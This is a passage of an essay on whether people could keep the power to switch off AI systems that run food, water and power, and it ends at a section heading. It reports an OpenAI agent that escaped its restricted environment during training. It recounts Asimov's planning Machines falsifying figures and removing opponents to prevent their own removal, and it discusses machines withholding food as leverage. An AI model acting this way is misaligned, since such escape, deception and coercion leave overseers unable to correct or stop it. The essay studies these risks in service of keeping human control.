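People and machines could compete for farmland, because land used for crops could produce electricity instead. A hectare that yields 3.5 tonnes of wheat provides about 14 megawatt-hours of food energy. Solar panels on the same hectare in northern Europe might generate around 450 megawatt-hours a year, about thirty times as much. Machines that wanted electricity could outbid bakers for almost any field. Landowners would gain, but most of the region's million people own no fields.

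Enforcement is also harder with food than with most goods. If the machines stopped delivering flour and demanded a larger share of the region's electricity, a court could order them to deliver and fine them if they didn't. The fine would give them a reason to comply, because they now have property to lose. But a commercial lawsuit can take months, and the bakeries may have only a few weeks of flour, so the region would probably give them the electricity. Many countries limit strikes in essential services for this reason, but a similar rule for machines would require a replacement supplier in case they broke it.

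Salib and Goldstein suggest that a threat to wreck the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency might deter machines from attacking. They estimate that this would hurt the machines badly and people only modestly. That is plausible today, but it would be wrong for a region whose harvesters and ovens depended on the same chips.

The machines would need protection as well, since human judges and juries would decide their cases and a human parliament could confiscate their savings. The proposal compares them to foreign companies, which can't vote but which states rarely tax into ruin, because the states would lose the benefits of their business. The comparison is fair while people want more of what the machines sell, but it is less reassuring to the machines if voters blame them for food prices.

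### The case for machine rule

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the world economy, and war and hunger have ended. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief official, notices small errors that should not happen. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico is behind schedule, and a food plant in China is laying people off. He suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines.

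The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Their most basic rule is to protect humanity from harm, and they have concluded that losing the Machines would harm humanity. They therefore arrange small losses that lead to their opponents' removal from their positions. The man who ran the food plant gets another job, where he can do no damage. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it did not understand.

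Byerley still has his office and legal authority, but he couldn't use that authority against the Machines because he can't tell which of their figures are true. Asimov leaves the reader to decide whether this is a happy ending, and some people have seriously argued that it would be.

The argument that the most competent should rule is much older than computers. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. Someone who accepts the comparison should prefer the most competent ruler available, which may in time be a machine. The idea has some public support. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 percent of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm.

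Competence is a good reason to let machines decide when to sow, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a region should plough up a meadow to make bread cheaper, because people who agree on every fact about the meadow can still want different things.

Supporters also claim that machines would be impartial. Calvin says in an earlier Asimov story, "Evidence" (1946), that a robot in government would be "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that with its help public tenders would be "100% free of corruption". A program has no relatives to favor, but people choose the rules it applies and maintain its software, and anyone who wants to rig a tender can try to influence those people.

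A third group thinks that machines should inherit the world. In his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and said that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, wrote in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear" what he called an inevitable succession from humanity to AI.

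The comparison with children is partly right, since loving parents don't expect to rule their children forever. But children grow up among people, usually care about their parents, and don't need their parents' land while their parents are still living on it. Machines would be worthy heirs only if they carried on something that people value. The prime-number machine would be a capable successor, but few parents would feel that it continued the family. Even if succession were inevitable, as Sutton believes, that would not make it good.

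### A kind master

Asimov's Machines treat people well, but by the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, people who are treated well may still be unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. A slave whose kind master gives no unwelcome orders for years is still not free, because the master could give one tomorrow, and a prudent slave will watch the master's moods.

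On this account, people who ate well under machine rule for fifty years would be unfree the whole time unless they had some power over the machines. The objection also applies to sharing control. If people bought all their bread from machines that could refuse to sell, they would have to please the machines even if every contract were voluntary. Several competing suppliers would reduce that dependence.

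Defenders of machine rule can reply that a machine that can't be cruel differs from a master who chooses not to be. Asimov's story suggests that this difference is not enough, because the Machines can't harm humanity but they decide what counts as harm, and the manager of the food plant has no one to appeal to.

They can also say that only an agent can dominate anyone. A drought restricts a farmer's choices but does not dominate him, and Pettit distinguishes domination from natural obstacles. If the planning system is only a mechanism, it too might restrict people without dominating them. This argument is close to Calvin's answer to Byerley. But if people set the mechanism's aims, those people dominate the rest. If the system forms its own plans and removes the individuals who obstruct them, it seems more like a master than a natural obstacle.

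The most useful reply comes from Pettit's own political theory, which allows judges and independent officials whom voters don't control day by day, as long as citizens can challenge their decisions and change the terms on which they serve. A parliament could appoint machines to manage its grain reserve for five years and remain free in Pettit's sense, provided it could dismiss them at the end and still feed people.

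### Decisions that people can't follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher doubts that people could mount such challenges. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), he uses the word *algocracy* for government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in decisions. He argues that a good result is not enough to make a decision legitimate, and that the people who have to live with it should also be able to understand the reasons for it and take part in making it. Algorithms may give better results by methods that nobody can follow, so people will face more pressure to give up that understanding as the algorithms improve.

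Suppose a machine cuts the flour supply to one district by a tenth. A resident asks why and receives a plan with 40 million variables. Nobody has hidden anything from her, but she can't tell whether the cut was necessary, a mistake or a punishment.

Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of some decisions, but they would lose the benefits, and in the case of food they might go hungry. Or they could accommodate the algorithms by reviewing the decisions or by improving their own ability to understand them. He doubts that either response would be enough.

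One answer to Danaher is that people already obey decisions they don't understand. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and hardly anyone has read the whole tax code. But some economists and lawyers do understand these things and can speak up for everyone else. There might be no such experts for a planning system far beyond human ability.

People can also contest a decision without understanding how the machine reached it. The resident could ask for the best plan that spares her district, and how much more it would require. If that plan needs 2 percent more wheat, people in the region can debate whether fairness justifies the extra wheat. A second, independently built machine could check that the alternative was described accurately. This would not satisfy Danaher completely, because people would be judging options that machines had prepared, but it would give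 them something definite to vote on.

Courts can also block systems they can't check. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that flagged people as possible welfare cheats, partly because neither the public nor the court could verify how it worked. The government managed without SyRI, but a court would find it much harder to block a system that planned the country's harvest.

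### Emancipating the machines

If machines have interests of their own, Pettit's objection also applies to the people who own them. According to Elon University, the *Wired* article on Moravec's future compared people in it to "slave owners whose servants never complain". A machine that never complains may be content, may be unable to suffer, or may have learned during training not to complain. Freitas and Gilbreath remark that sufficiently humanlike machines might have to be emancipated.

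This is a moral reason for machine rights, separate from the safety argument, but Salib and Goldstein prefer not to rest their case on it. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing, scientists have several rival theories of consciousness, and people's treatment of factory-farmed animals suggests that they seldom grant rights out of kindness when that requires sacrifice. People can, by contrast, observe behaviour. Salib and Goldstein add that the right to earn and spend might serve a machine's welfare better than a list of protections, because the machine may know better than people do what benefits it.

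The two reasons lead to different laws. Someone concerned only with safety can deny machines privacy and the right to copy themselves, as Salib and Goldstein do. Those limits would let the state read the machines' minds and decide whether they could have offspring, which anyone who regards the machines as persons would find hard to defend.

Emancipating the machines would also change who runs the farms, since free workers can leave. A farm labourer can quit today without endangering the food supply, because other people will take the job. But a region's tractors might all run copies of one program with the same goals, and if one copy had a good reason to stop growing wheat, the others would have it too.

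## Could people switch the machines off and still eat?

Being able to switch off a machine is of little use to people who can't survive without it. The NASA team of 1980 described an "unpluggability problem" with two parts. The first was whether a machine could learn to protect its plug, and the second was whether people might depend on it too heavily to pull the plug even if it couldn't. The team raised the second part with its question about the Social Security Administration. Freitas and Gilbreath added that many people would like to undo the industrial revolution, but could not do it "without the sacrifice of hundreds of millions of human lives".

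They gave no calculation for that figure. They also left open whether people should insist on life-and-death control over machines as a condition of having them. A rough calculation is easy for food, and it shows when switching the machines off would amount to suicide, as Kaczynski claimed, and when it wouldn't.

### How long the food lasts

Suppose a region switches off its machines. It has enough food stored to meet its full need for *R* days, and people working without the machines can produce a share *h* of what it eats. The stocks supply the remaining 1 − *h* of each day's food, so they last *R*/(1 − *h*) days.

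With 60 days of stock, the result depends heavily on *h*:

| Share of food people can supply by hand | Days until the stocks run out |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A quarter | 80 |
| Half | 120 |
| Three quarters | 240 |
| Nine tenths | 600 |

If the region needs 240 days to restore its full supply, *h* must be at least 0.75. These numbers are illustrative, though 240 days is a reasonable guess for a region that must wait for its next wheat harvest.

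If rationing limits everyone to 80 percent of the normal amount of food, the stocks shrink by only 0.8 − *h* a day, and the region can get through the 240 days with *h* at 0.55. Stocks are highest just after the harvest and lowest just before it, so a parliament that could safely stop the machines in September might not be able to in June.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has put world cereal stocks in recent seasons at about 30 percent of a year's use, or roughly 110 days. China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks, so most other countries have much less than that average. But people eat less than half of the world's cereals directly. Much of the rest goes to animals, and people could eat that grain in a shortage.

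Some governments plan for a long interruption. Switzerland requires companies to keep three to four months' supply of staples such as wheat, rice, sugar and cooking oil. Finland aims to hold at least six months' supply of grain. Britain has no public food stockpile and relies on what farms, companies and households happen to have. A country with four months' stock could last eight months if people supplied half of its food by hand.

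The same formula applies to the other vital functions, but they leave less margin than food does. A town's water towers may hold a day's supply. An electricity grid stores very little compared with what it delivers, so *R* is close to zero, and people must be able to supply nearly all the essential power themselves from the first hour.

### Farming without industry

The best estimates of *h* come from research on a worse disaster, in which electricity fails worldwide because of a solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a cyberattack or a very deadly pandemic. Exploratory work by the engineer David Denkenberger and colleagues suggested that crop yields could then fall to preindustrial levels. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), which Denkenberger co-wrote, gives a more detailed estimate.

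They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57 percent of the calories in the human diet. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For each cell they collected the yield, the climate, the soil and four things that farmers control: nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and the use of machinery. They then fitted a statistical model of the form

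ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each *x* is one of these factors and each β measures its effect. Because the model works with the logarithm of the yield, each factor raises or lowers the prediction by a percentage. To simulate the disaster, the researchers kept the climate and soil as they were, cut the other inputs and calculated the yields again.

In the first year, farmers can still run their machines on stored diesel, which Moersdorf and colleagues estimate would meet farming's needs for a little more than a year. Fertiliser and pesticide fall to about a tenth of normal, and irrigation that depends on powered pumps stops. After the first year, the fuel and pesticide are gone, draft cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only fertiliser.

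| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

These are world averages. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

If the bread region grows just enough wheat for itself and suffers the average loss, *h* is 0.63 in the first year, and 60 days of stock last about 160 days. Once its diesel and fertiliser run out, *h* is 0.52 and the same stock lasts 125 days. If the loss is 75 percent, the stock lasts 80 days. But if the region normally grows twice what it eats and exports half, it still has enough after a 48 percent loss, so a country's surplus in ordinary years may protect it better than its stored grain does.

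The study probably understates the loss in some ways. Moersdorf and colleagues left out improved seed varieties because they had no suitable data, and they say this makes the estimated losses too small. Their model also predicted low yields poorly, and those are the yields that matter here. They assume that some transport keeps running and that farmers have enough working animals. At their ratio of one animal per five hectares, the bread region's 21,000 hectares would need 4,200 trained cattle, and a region farmed by driverless tractors would probably have none.

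A deeper problem with the comparison is that the places that farm without machines today have farmers who have always done so. The model can estimate what such a place produces, but not what would happen if a region of former office workers had to start farming that way in the spring.

In another respect, the study is too pessimistic for this question, because switching off a controlling intelligence need not mean losing electricity, diesel or fertiliser. If the tractors have a seat and a steering wheel, people can drive them, and yields might hardly fall. But if the manufacturer has left out the cab to save money, the region is much closer to the scenario with the 4,200 cattle. Pumps and mills likewise need manual controls, such as a hand-operated valve or a wall switch. How much food a region could produce after a shutdown may therefore depend more on whether people can work its machines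 by hand than on how intelligent the machines are.

### Three real interruptions

Vital services fail often enough to show how people restore them, but no failure has lasted long enough to test a country's grain stocks.

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over the control-room computers of three electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. According to a March 2016 report by the SANS Institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, the hackers opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They then wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for a long time afterwards.

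The crews succeeded because the breakers had manual controls that no hacker could reach, and because they knew which breakers to close and in what order. If either had been missing, the blackout would have lasted much longer.

In June 2025 a cyberattack disrupted United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large American grocery distributor that supplies Whole Foods supermarkets. The company discovered the intrusion on June 5 and took some systems offline. By June 10 a Whole Foods in New York had empty shelves, which Grantham-Philips (2025) photographed for *Cyberattack on Whole Foods supplier that left store shelves bare*. UNFI (2025) reported that most of its distribution centres were shipping again by June 13, with staff using "manual workarounds" where necessary. It had restored its core systems by June 26, three weeks after the discovery.

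The company's own figures give a rough estimate of how well it coped. Claims Journal (2025) reported a loss of $350 million to $400 million in sales, against expected sales of about $31.7 billion for the year. If the whole loss fell within those three weeks, UNFI still sold about four fifths of what it normally would have. That would put *h* at around 0.8, although computer systems that had already come back account for part of this. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) puts the cost of extra labour, spoiled food and inefficient manual work at $20 million.

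UNFI had people who could pack a lorry from a paper list, and shoppers who found an empty shelf could try another supermarket. The region in the earlier bread examples has neither fallback, because machines do all the work and every mill and bakery depends on them.

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 was larger and faster. At 12:33 p.m., continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The German university FAU (2025) reported that the blackout affected about 60 million people. According to Power Peak Digest, operators had restored Portugal's transmission grid by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00.

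Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a "black start", in which a few stations, often hydroelectric ones, start without outside power. Each supplies a small part of the grid, and operators then join the parts together. After Spain's blackout in April 2025, some of the first attempts failed. Operators restored the grid largely with hydroelectric and gas power stations and with electricity from France and Morocco, which still had power. A country that switched off its grid at the same time as its neighbours would have to restart it without their help.

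The blackout also shows the risk of relying too much on manual control. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes how a rapid rise in voltage made generators disconnect one after another. Spain had equipment that could have helped hold the voltage down, but operators connected it manually, and only about 58 percent of its capacity was in use at 12:32. They could not connect the rest in time. The briefing recommends better automatic voltage control and better black-start capability and testing.

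People were too slow to prevent the collapse but could bring the power back in hours. A region might sensibly let machines run its grid from second to second while keeping enough engineers to restart it without the machines.

### Skills that fade

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why the region may not have those engineers when it needs them. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again when he has to take the controls, and by then something has already gone wrong.

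Bainbridge noticed that many operators of her day were good at supervising automatic plants because they had once run similar plants by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. She also argued that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Managers are likely to spend less on it instead, since it is hard to justify training for a failure that has not happened in ten years.

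Later studies, most of them small, support her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well without its automatic systems, but they had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed. If a similar pattern held in the bread region, an old farmer could still drive a tractor but would struggle to plan the harvest.

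A study from Poland suggests that skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at doctors who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients. A few months later, when they worked without it, they found one in only 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. But these doctors were experienced specialists who still did the examinations themselves, whereas the millers in the bread region would have stopped milling altogether.

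Retirement would act more slowly than lack of practice, but its effects would last longer. Suppose a region starts with enough trained people to supply all its food by hand, 3 percent of them retire each year and nobody replaces them. If output falls in proportion, *h* drops below 0.75 in the tenth year. With 60 days of stock and 240 days needed to restore supply, the region can then no longer switch off the machines without running out of food. There would be no visible sign of this change, because food would still arrive as usual.

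### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

During a training exercise on September 20, 2026, an agent built by OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, found a way to reach an outside chatbot and asked it for help, although it was supposed to have no internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic safety switch failed to trigger, and that staff shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences again. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use lets the model act on other systems, for example by running programs or searching the web.

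OpenAI resumed training and internal use of those models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the tests had found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let agents escape their restricted environments. People did not do the repair work alone, since OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for these flaws.

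The pause shows that a company can stop very capable systems when it is worried about them, even under strong commercial pressure. But OpenAI was in an easy position, because the pause delayed its own research without interrupting its staff's food supply.

Suppose instead that the paused models had been running a region's vital functions. If the region's stocks alone would last *R* days, people must supply at least 1 − *R*/11 of what it needs themselves to get through eleven days. The stock figures below are invented but plausible.

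| Service | Stock | Share people must supply themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Almost none | Nearly all |
| Tap water | 1 day | 91% |
| Bread and flour in shops and bakeries | 5 days | 55% |
| Grain in silos | 60 days | None |

The grain would easily outlast the pause, but few people could make food from it without power and water. The region's ability to stop its machines is limited by the service with the weakest fallback, so spending money on silos would not help if the water supply failed.

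Also, no one would have known on September 20 that eleven days would be enough. OpenAI set conditions for resuming but no end date, and the engineers could have found a flaw that took months to repair. A water company in the same position would have had to weigh a danger it did not yet understand against the certainty that taps would run dry, and it would have been under great pressure to keep the system running while it investigated. Dependence would therefore weaken people's power to stop the system long before removing that power, because they would wait for stronger evidence of danger before using it.

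A region could switch off only its most intelligent systems, just as OpenAI's pause covered only its most capable models. It would then fall back on older, simpler systems, such as a thermostat in the greenhouse and a timer on the pump. These can't plan a harvest, but they also don't probe their own restrictions, and they would reduce the number of people the region needs in an emergency.

### Keeping the power to stop

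A law can require a stop button, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, but people will press it only if they can cope with the consequences. The simplest way to prepare is to stockpile food, and a single region could afford large stocks. About 150 kilograms of wheat would give an adult enough calories to survive for 240 days, though the diet would be monotonous. At roughly $250 a tonne, that much wheat costs less than $40 a person, plus storage.

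If everyone in the world followed this plan, they would need about one and a half times the annual wheat harvest, and the buying would drive up the price of bread for people who can barely afford it now. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, which Denkenberger published with three colleagues in 2021, rejects storing several years' food because it would be too expensive, take many years to build up and make present malnutrition worse. The paper argues for a backup plan for feeding people after industry fails, even if governments also spend money on protecting the grid.

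Stocks give people time, so their value depends on what people can do in that time. If different suppliers' models run a region's mills, power stations and waterworks, people have less to do, because the region can stop one model and keep the others. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on surviving global catastrophes, found that decentralisation and self-sufficiency, especially in food, were among the factors that researchers most often linked to resilience. Much of that literature consists of models and expert judgment, because there have been few such catastrophes to study.

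Systems that look separate may share a weak part. While testing its defences during the pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, including some built with popular web software. One company might control a region's mills and a rival its power stations, yet both could have Brotli installed. Hand-operated breakers and valves are more reliably separate because they have no software.

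Drills keep people in practice, and they also measure *h*. Until a region tries to run without its machines, its estimate of what people can do is a guess. Suppose officials believe that *h* is 0.8, so that 60 days of stock would last 300 days. They switch off the machines in one district for a week and find that *h* is only 0.6, which means the same stock would last 150 days. A drill in one district is a much safer way to learn this than an emergency in all of them, because the other districts can still send food.

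A drill can do harm, since a mistake at a waterworks could make people ill. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and using simulators for situations too dangerous to practise. But she noted that nobody can program a simulator for a fault that nobody has thought of.

The people are probably the hardest part to keep, because the region would have to pay them to practise trades it hopes never to need. Countries pay for armies and fire brigades on similar terms. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping the subject, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The Academy could restart the lessons easily because the old textbooks and some of the old teachers were still around.

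A parliament might publish the results of its drills so that voters could see whether they still had the power to stop the machines. But anyone bargaining with the region would see the results too. A foreign owner would have little to gain by threatening to withhold flour if the region could hold out for 300 days, but if it could hold out for only 40, he would know how long he had to wait for it to give in.

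## Could the machines carry on without people?

People who depend on machines to survive still have bargaining power if the machines need human labor. A flour mill that needs a human mechanic once a month will stop soon after the mechanics walk out, however intelligent its controller is. Such work gives people a veto until machines can do it themselves or no longer need it done.

The strength of people's veto over the machines depends on closure, the degree to which a system can meet its own needs without outside supplies. NASA's lunar factory is a useful case because its designers could not assume that anyone would be nearby to supply what it lacked.

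### A factory that copies itself

Freitas and Gilbreath describe a 100-ton seed, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Over one working year, robots would unpack it into a disc-shaped factory 120 metres across. Some would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and others would put up a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract the elements. One section would turn the elements into parts, and another would assemble the parts into machines.

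After that, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components every working year, enough for one copy. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon is dark half the time. With simple doubling, 512 factories would be producing a total of 51,200 tons a year after ten working years. The report also says that output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years, but these are working years, so it would take twenty calendar years. This higher figure assumes that all the factories work together on each new one, which multiplies their number by about 2.7 each working year instead of 2.

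*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, assumes that an average part weighs 100 grams. The seed would then contain about a million parts, of perhaps a thousand kinds, and a casting robot would have to shape a mould for one part every 30 seconds. To prove that the factory could make all of them, the team would have needed a complete parts list, and it estimated that analysing even a simple system this way would take tens of thousands of hours. It called a rigorous proof "beyond the scope of the present study" and argued instead that the factory was plausible because most machines consist of parts it could make, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes.

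Chips are the weak point. The appendix leaves them to a separate paper and estimates that the equipment for making them would weigh 7 tons. But chips were much simpler in 1980, and just one of the machines that print today's most advanced chips weighs more than the whole lunar seed.

### Checking the closure figures

Freitas and Gilbreath take their range of 90 to 96 percent closure from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. For the lunar factory, the team calculated only how much of each chemical element the factory could get from the soil.

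The share of its elements that the factory could obtain from soil depended on how much it dug. With between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, it could obtain more than 90 percent of the elements by weight. To obtain all of them, it needed 45 kilograms of soil if the design used 18 elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 that American industry used. Because the last few percent required so much more soil, the team thought it might be better to settle for 90 to 95 percent and import the rest from Earth. It gave as examples microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make.

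Even these figures are optimistic, because a factory that has silicon still needs a machine to turn it into chips, and that machine has parts of its own, some of which may also be missing. Suppose a factory lacks 1,000 kinds of part, and making each one requires, on average, 0.5 further kinds that it also lacks. The total comes to 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the total is 10,000. If it is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can never reach full closure. The team set out this condition but did not know the true average, and it wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

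The only machine economy with full closure is the world's industry, and billions of people work in it.

### Forty tons in every thousand

At 96 percent closure, the top of that range, people must supply 40 tons of parts for every 1,000 tons of new machines. If the machines' yearly output doubles ten times from 1,000 tons, it reaches 1,024,000 tons, and people must supply about 41,000 tons of parts a year.

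| Closure | Parts needed for 1,000 tons of machines | Parts needed after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tons | 102,400 tons |
| 96% | 40 tons | 40,960 tons |
| 99% | 10 tons | 10,240 tons |
| 99.9% | 1 ton | 1,024 tons |

The people who make the parts would have to expand their workshops a thousandfold. If they still made only 40 tons a year, the machines could complete all ten doublings only if their designers raised closure to 99.996 percent.

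Machines might gradually become able to carry on without people. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate the first machines remotely, and those machines would make only some of their own parts. Each generation would come closer to making all its own parts and running itself. In the paper's simple model, the result is at least 156 tons of machinery. A region whose machines improved in this way would lose its veto bit by bit, without anyone deciding to give it up.

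If people stop supplying the parts that only they can make, growth stops as soon as the stock of parts is gone, but the existing machines keep running. Suppose the machines in the bread region weigh 10,000 tons, including 400 tons of these parts, and a tenth of the parts fail each year. The machines then need 40 tons of spares a year, so 60 tons in store keeps them running normally for 18 months. After that, they strip broken machines for usable parts and lose about a tenth of their number each year, so half of them are still working eight years after people stopped the supply.

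Few populations could withhold spare parts long enough to stop the machines. If the machines or their owners withheld flour in return, a region with 60 days of food and little ability to farm by hand would give in years before the machines broke down. Withholding parts is therefore a good way to prevent the machines from expanding, but a poor way to settle a dispute over next month's food.

People's leverage takes effect much sooner when they do work that machines need every day. If human engineers still run the power stations, a walkout could stop most machines within hours, though people would lose their own electricity too.

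Stockpiles can keep factories running when supplies are interrupted. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene shut the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply much of the very pure quartz that chip-making depends on. The mines began to reopen within a few weeks, and the chip factories had enough in stock to keep working.

### Copying a program and building a machine

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test of how far machines still depend on people. An AI population is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, factories, power stations and robots left behind.

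Machines could copy their programs quickly, but carrying on without people would be harder because every running copy needs chips and electricity. Cotra expects that machines left alone might first make their programs smaller and more efficient. If they doubled efficiency three times, the same data centre could run eight times as many copies. When they eventually ran out of such savings, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Meanwhile, they would have to repair their existing equipment to keep their programs running.

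Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of machines might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Whether machines meet her test depends on which jobs people have handed over, as well as on what machines could do. If people still build and maintain the power stations, machines left without people might not get enough robots in place before the grid failed, even if they could have learned the job. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

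She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. During that period, a parliament might rely on a veto that no longer existed.

A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three milestones on the path, using farming as an example. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce at least some output without people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

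Farm machines cannot yet carry on without people. If nobody did any farm work, Cotra writes, the tractors and combines would just sit there and output would fall by 100 percent. If farmers lost their machines instead, she thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. That seems too high for yields per hectare, which Moersdorf and colleagues expect to fall by roughly half without industry, but it may be about right for output per farmer. Either way, people and machines can both be indispensable, which is her main point, so the two losses can add up to more than 100 percent.

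The veto also weakens at each of these milestones. Before adequacy, people can stop production completely by striking. Between adequacy and supremacy, a strike can only reduce or slow it. After supremacy, a strike would increase output.

Cotra thinks AI research may already be close to adequacy, and that it would reach parity a couple of years after adequacy and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Automating mines, chip factories and power stations would then mainly require building and deploying enough robots. She admits that nobody is likely to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to machines that could only just do it.

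### A debate about robots, mines and chips

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee gave dates for self-sufficient AI that were about forty years apart. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has reported on robots for years, put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His middle estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

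Lee relies largely on what happened to earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, probably because they need repairs and human help and make little profit. Driverless taxis took far longer than expected to go from handling 99 percent of situations correctly to handling nearly all of them. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

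He doubts that anyone is near that prototype. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal its cuts. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use to a business. If a million robots each broke down once a week, somebody would have to make 52 million repairs a year.

Cotra answered that robots are probably limited more by their software than by their hardware. Manufacturers already build humanoids by the thousand, but the robots can't yet do much. If better software fixed that, many robots would be ready to use. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, similarly argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That is plausible for steering a digger, but such an AI would not help a robot that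 can't feel what it is holding.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies could train AI on that knowledge, since demand for chips is high enough to make automating the work profitable. Cotra also suggests that the AI might be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

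A self-sufficient population of machines would have to finish this trial and error before its existing chips failed. They might last several years, which makes Cotra's second reply more credible for chips than for the electricity grid.

Lee's point about mines is harder to answer. Automating a chip factory would be profitable, but an economy also needs people to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. These jobs are scattered and varied, and many are too small to justify a specialized robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take them over at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together. She also thinks very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

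They would watch many of the same things, including the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. If robots improved quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential alongside simpler machines.

### Robot factories in 2026

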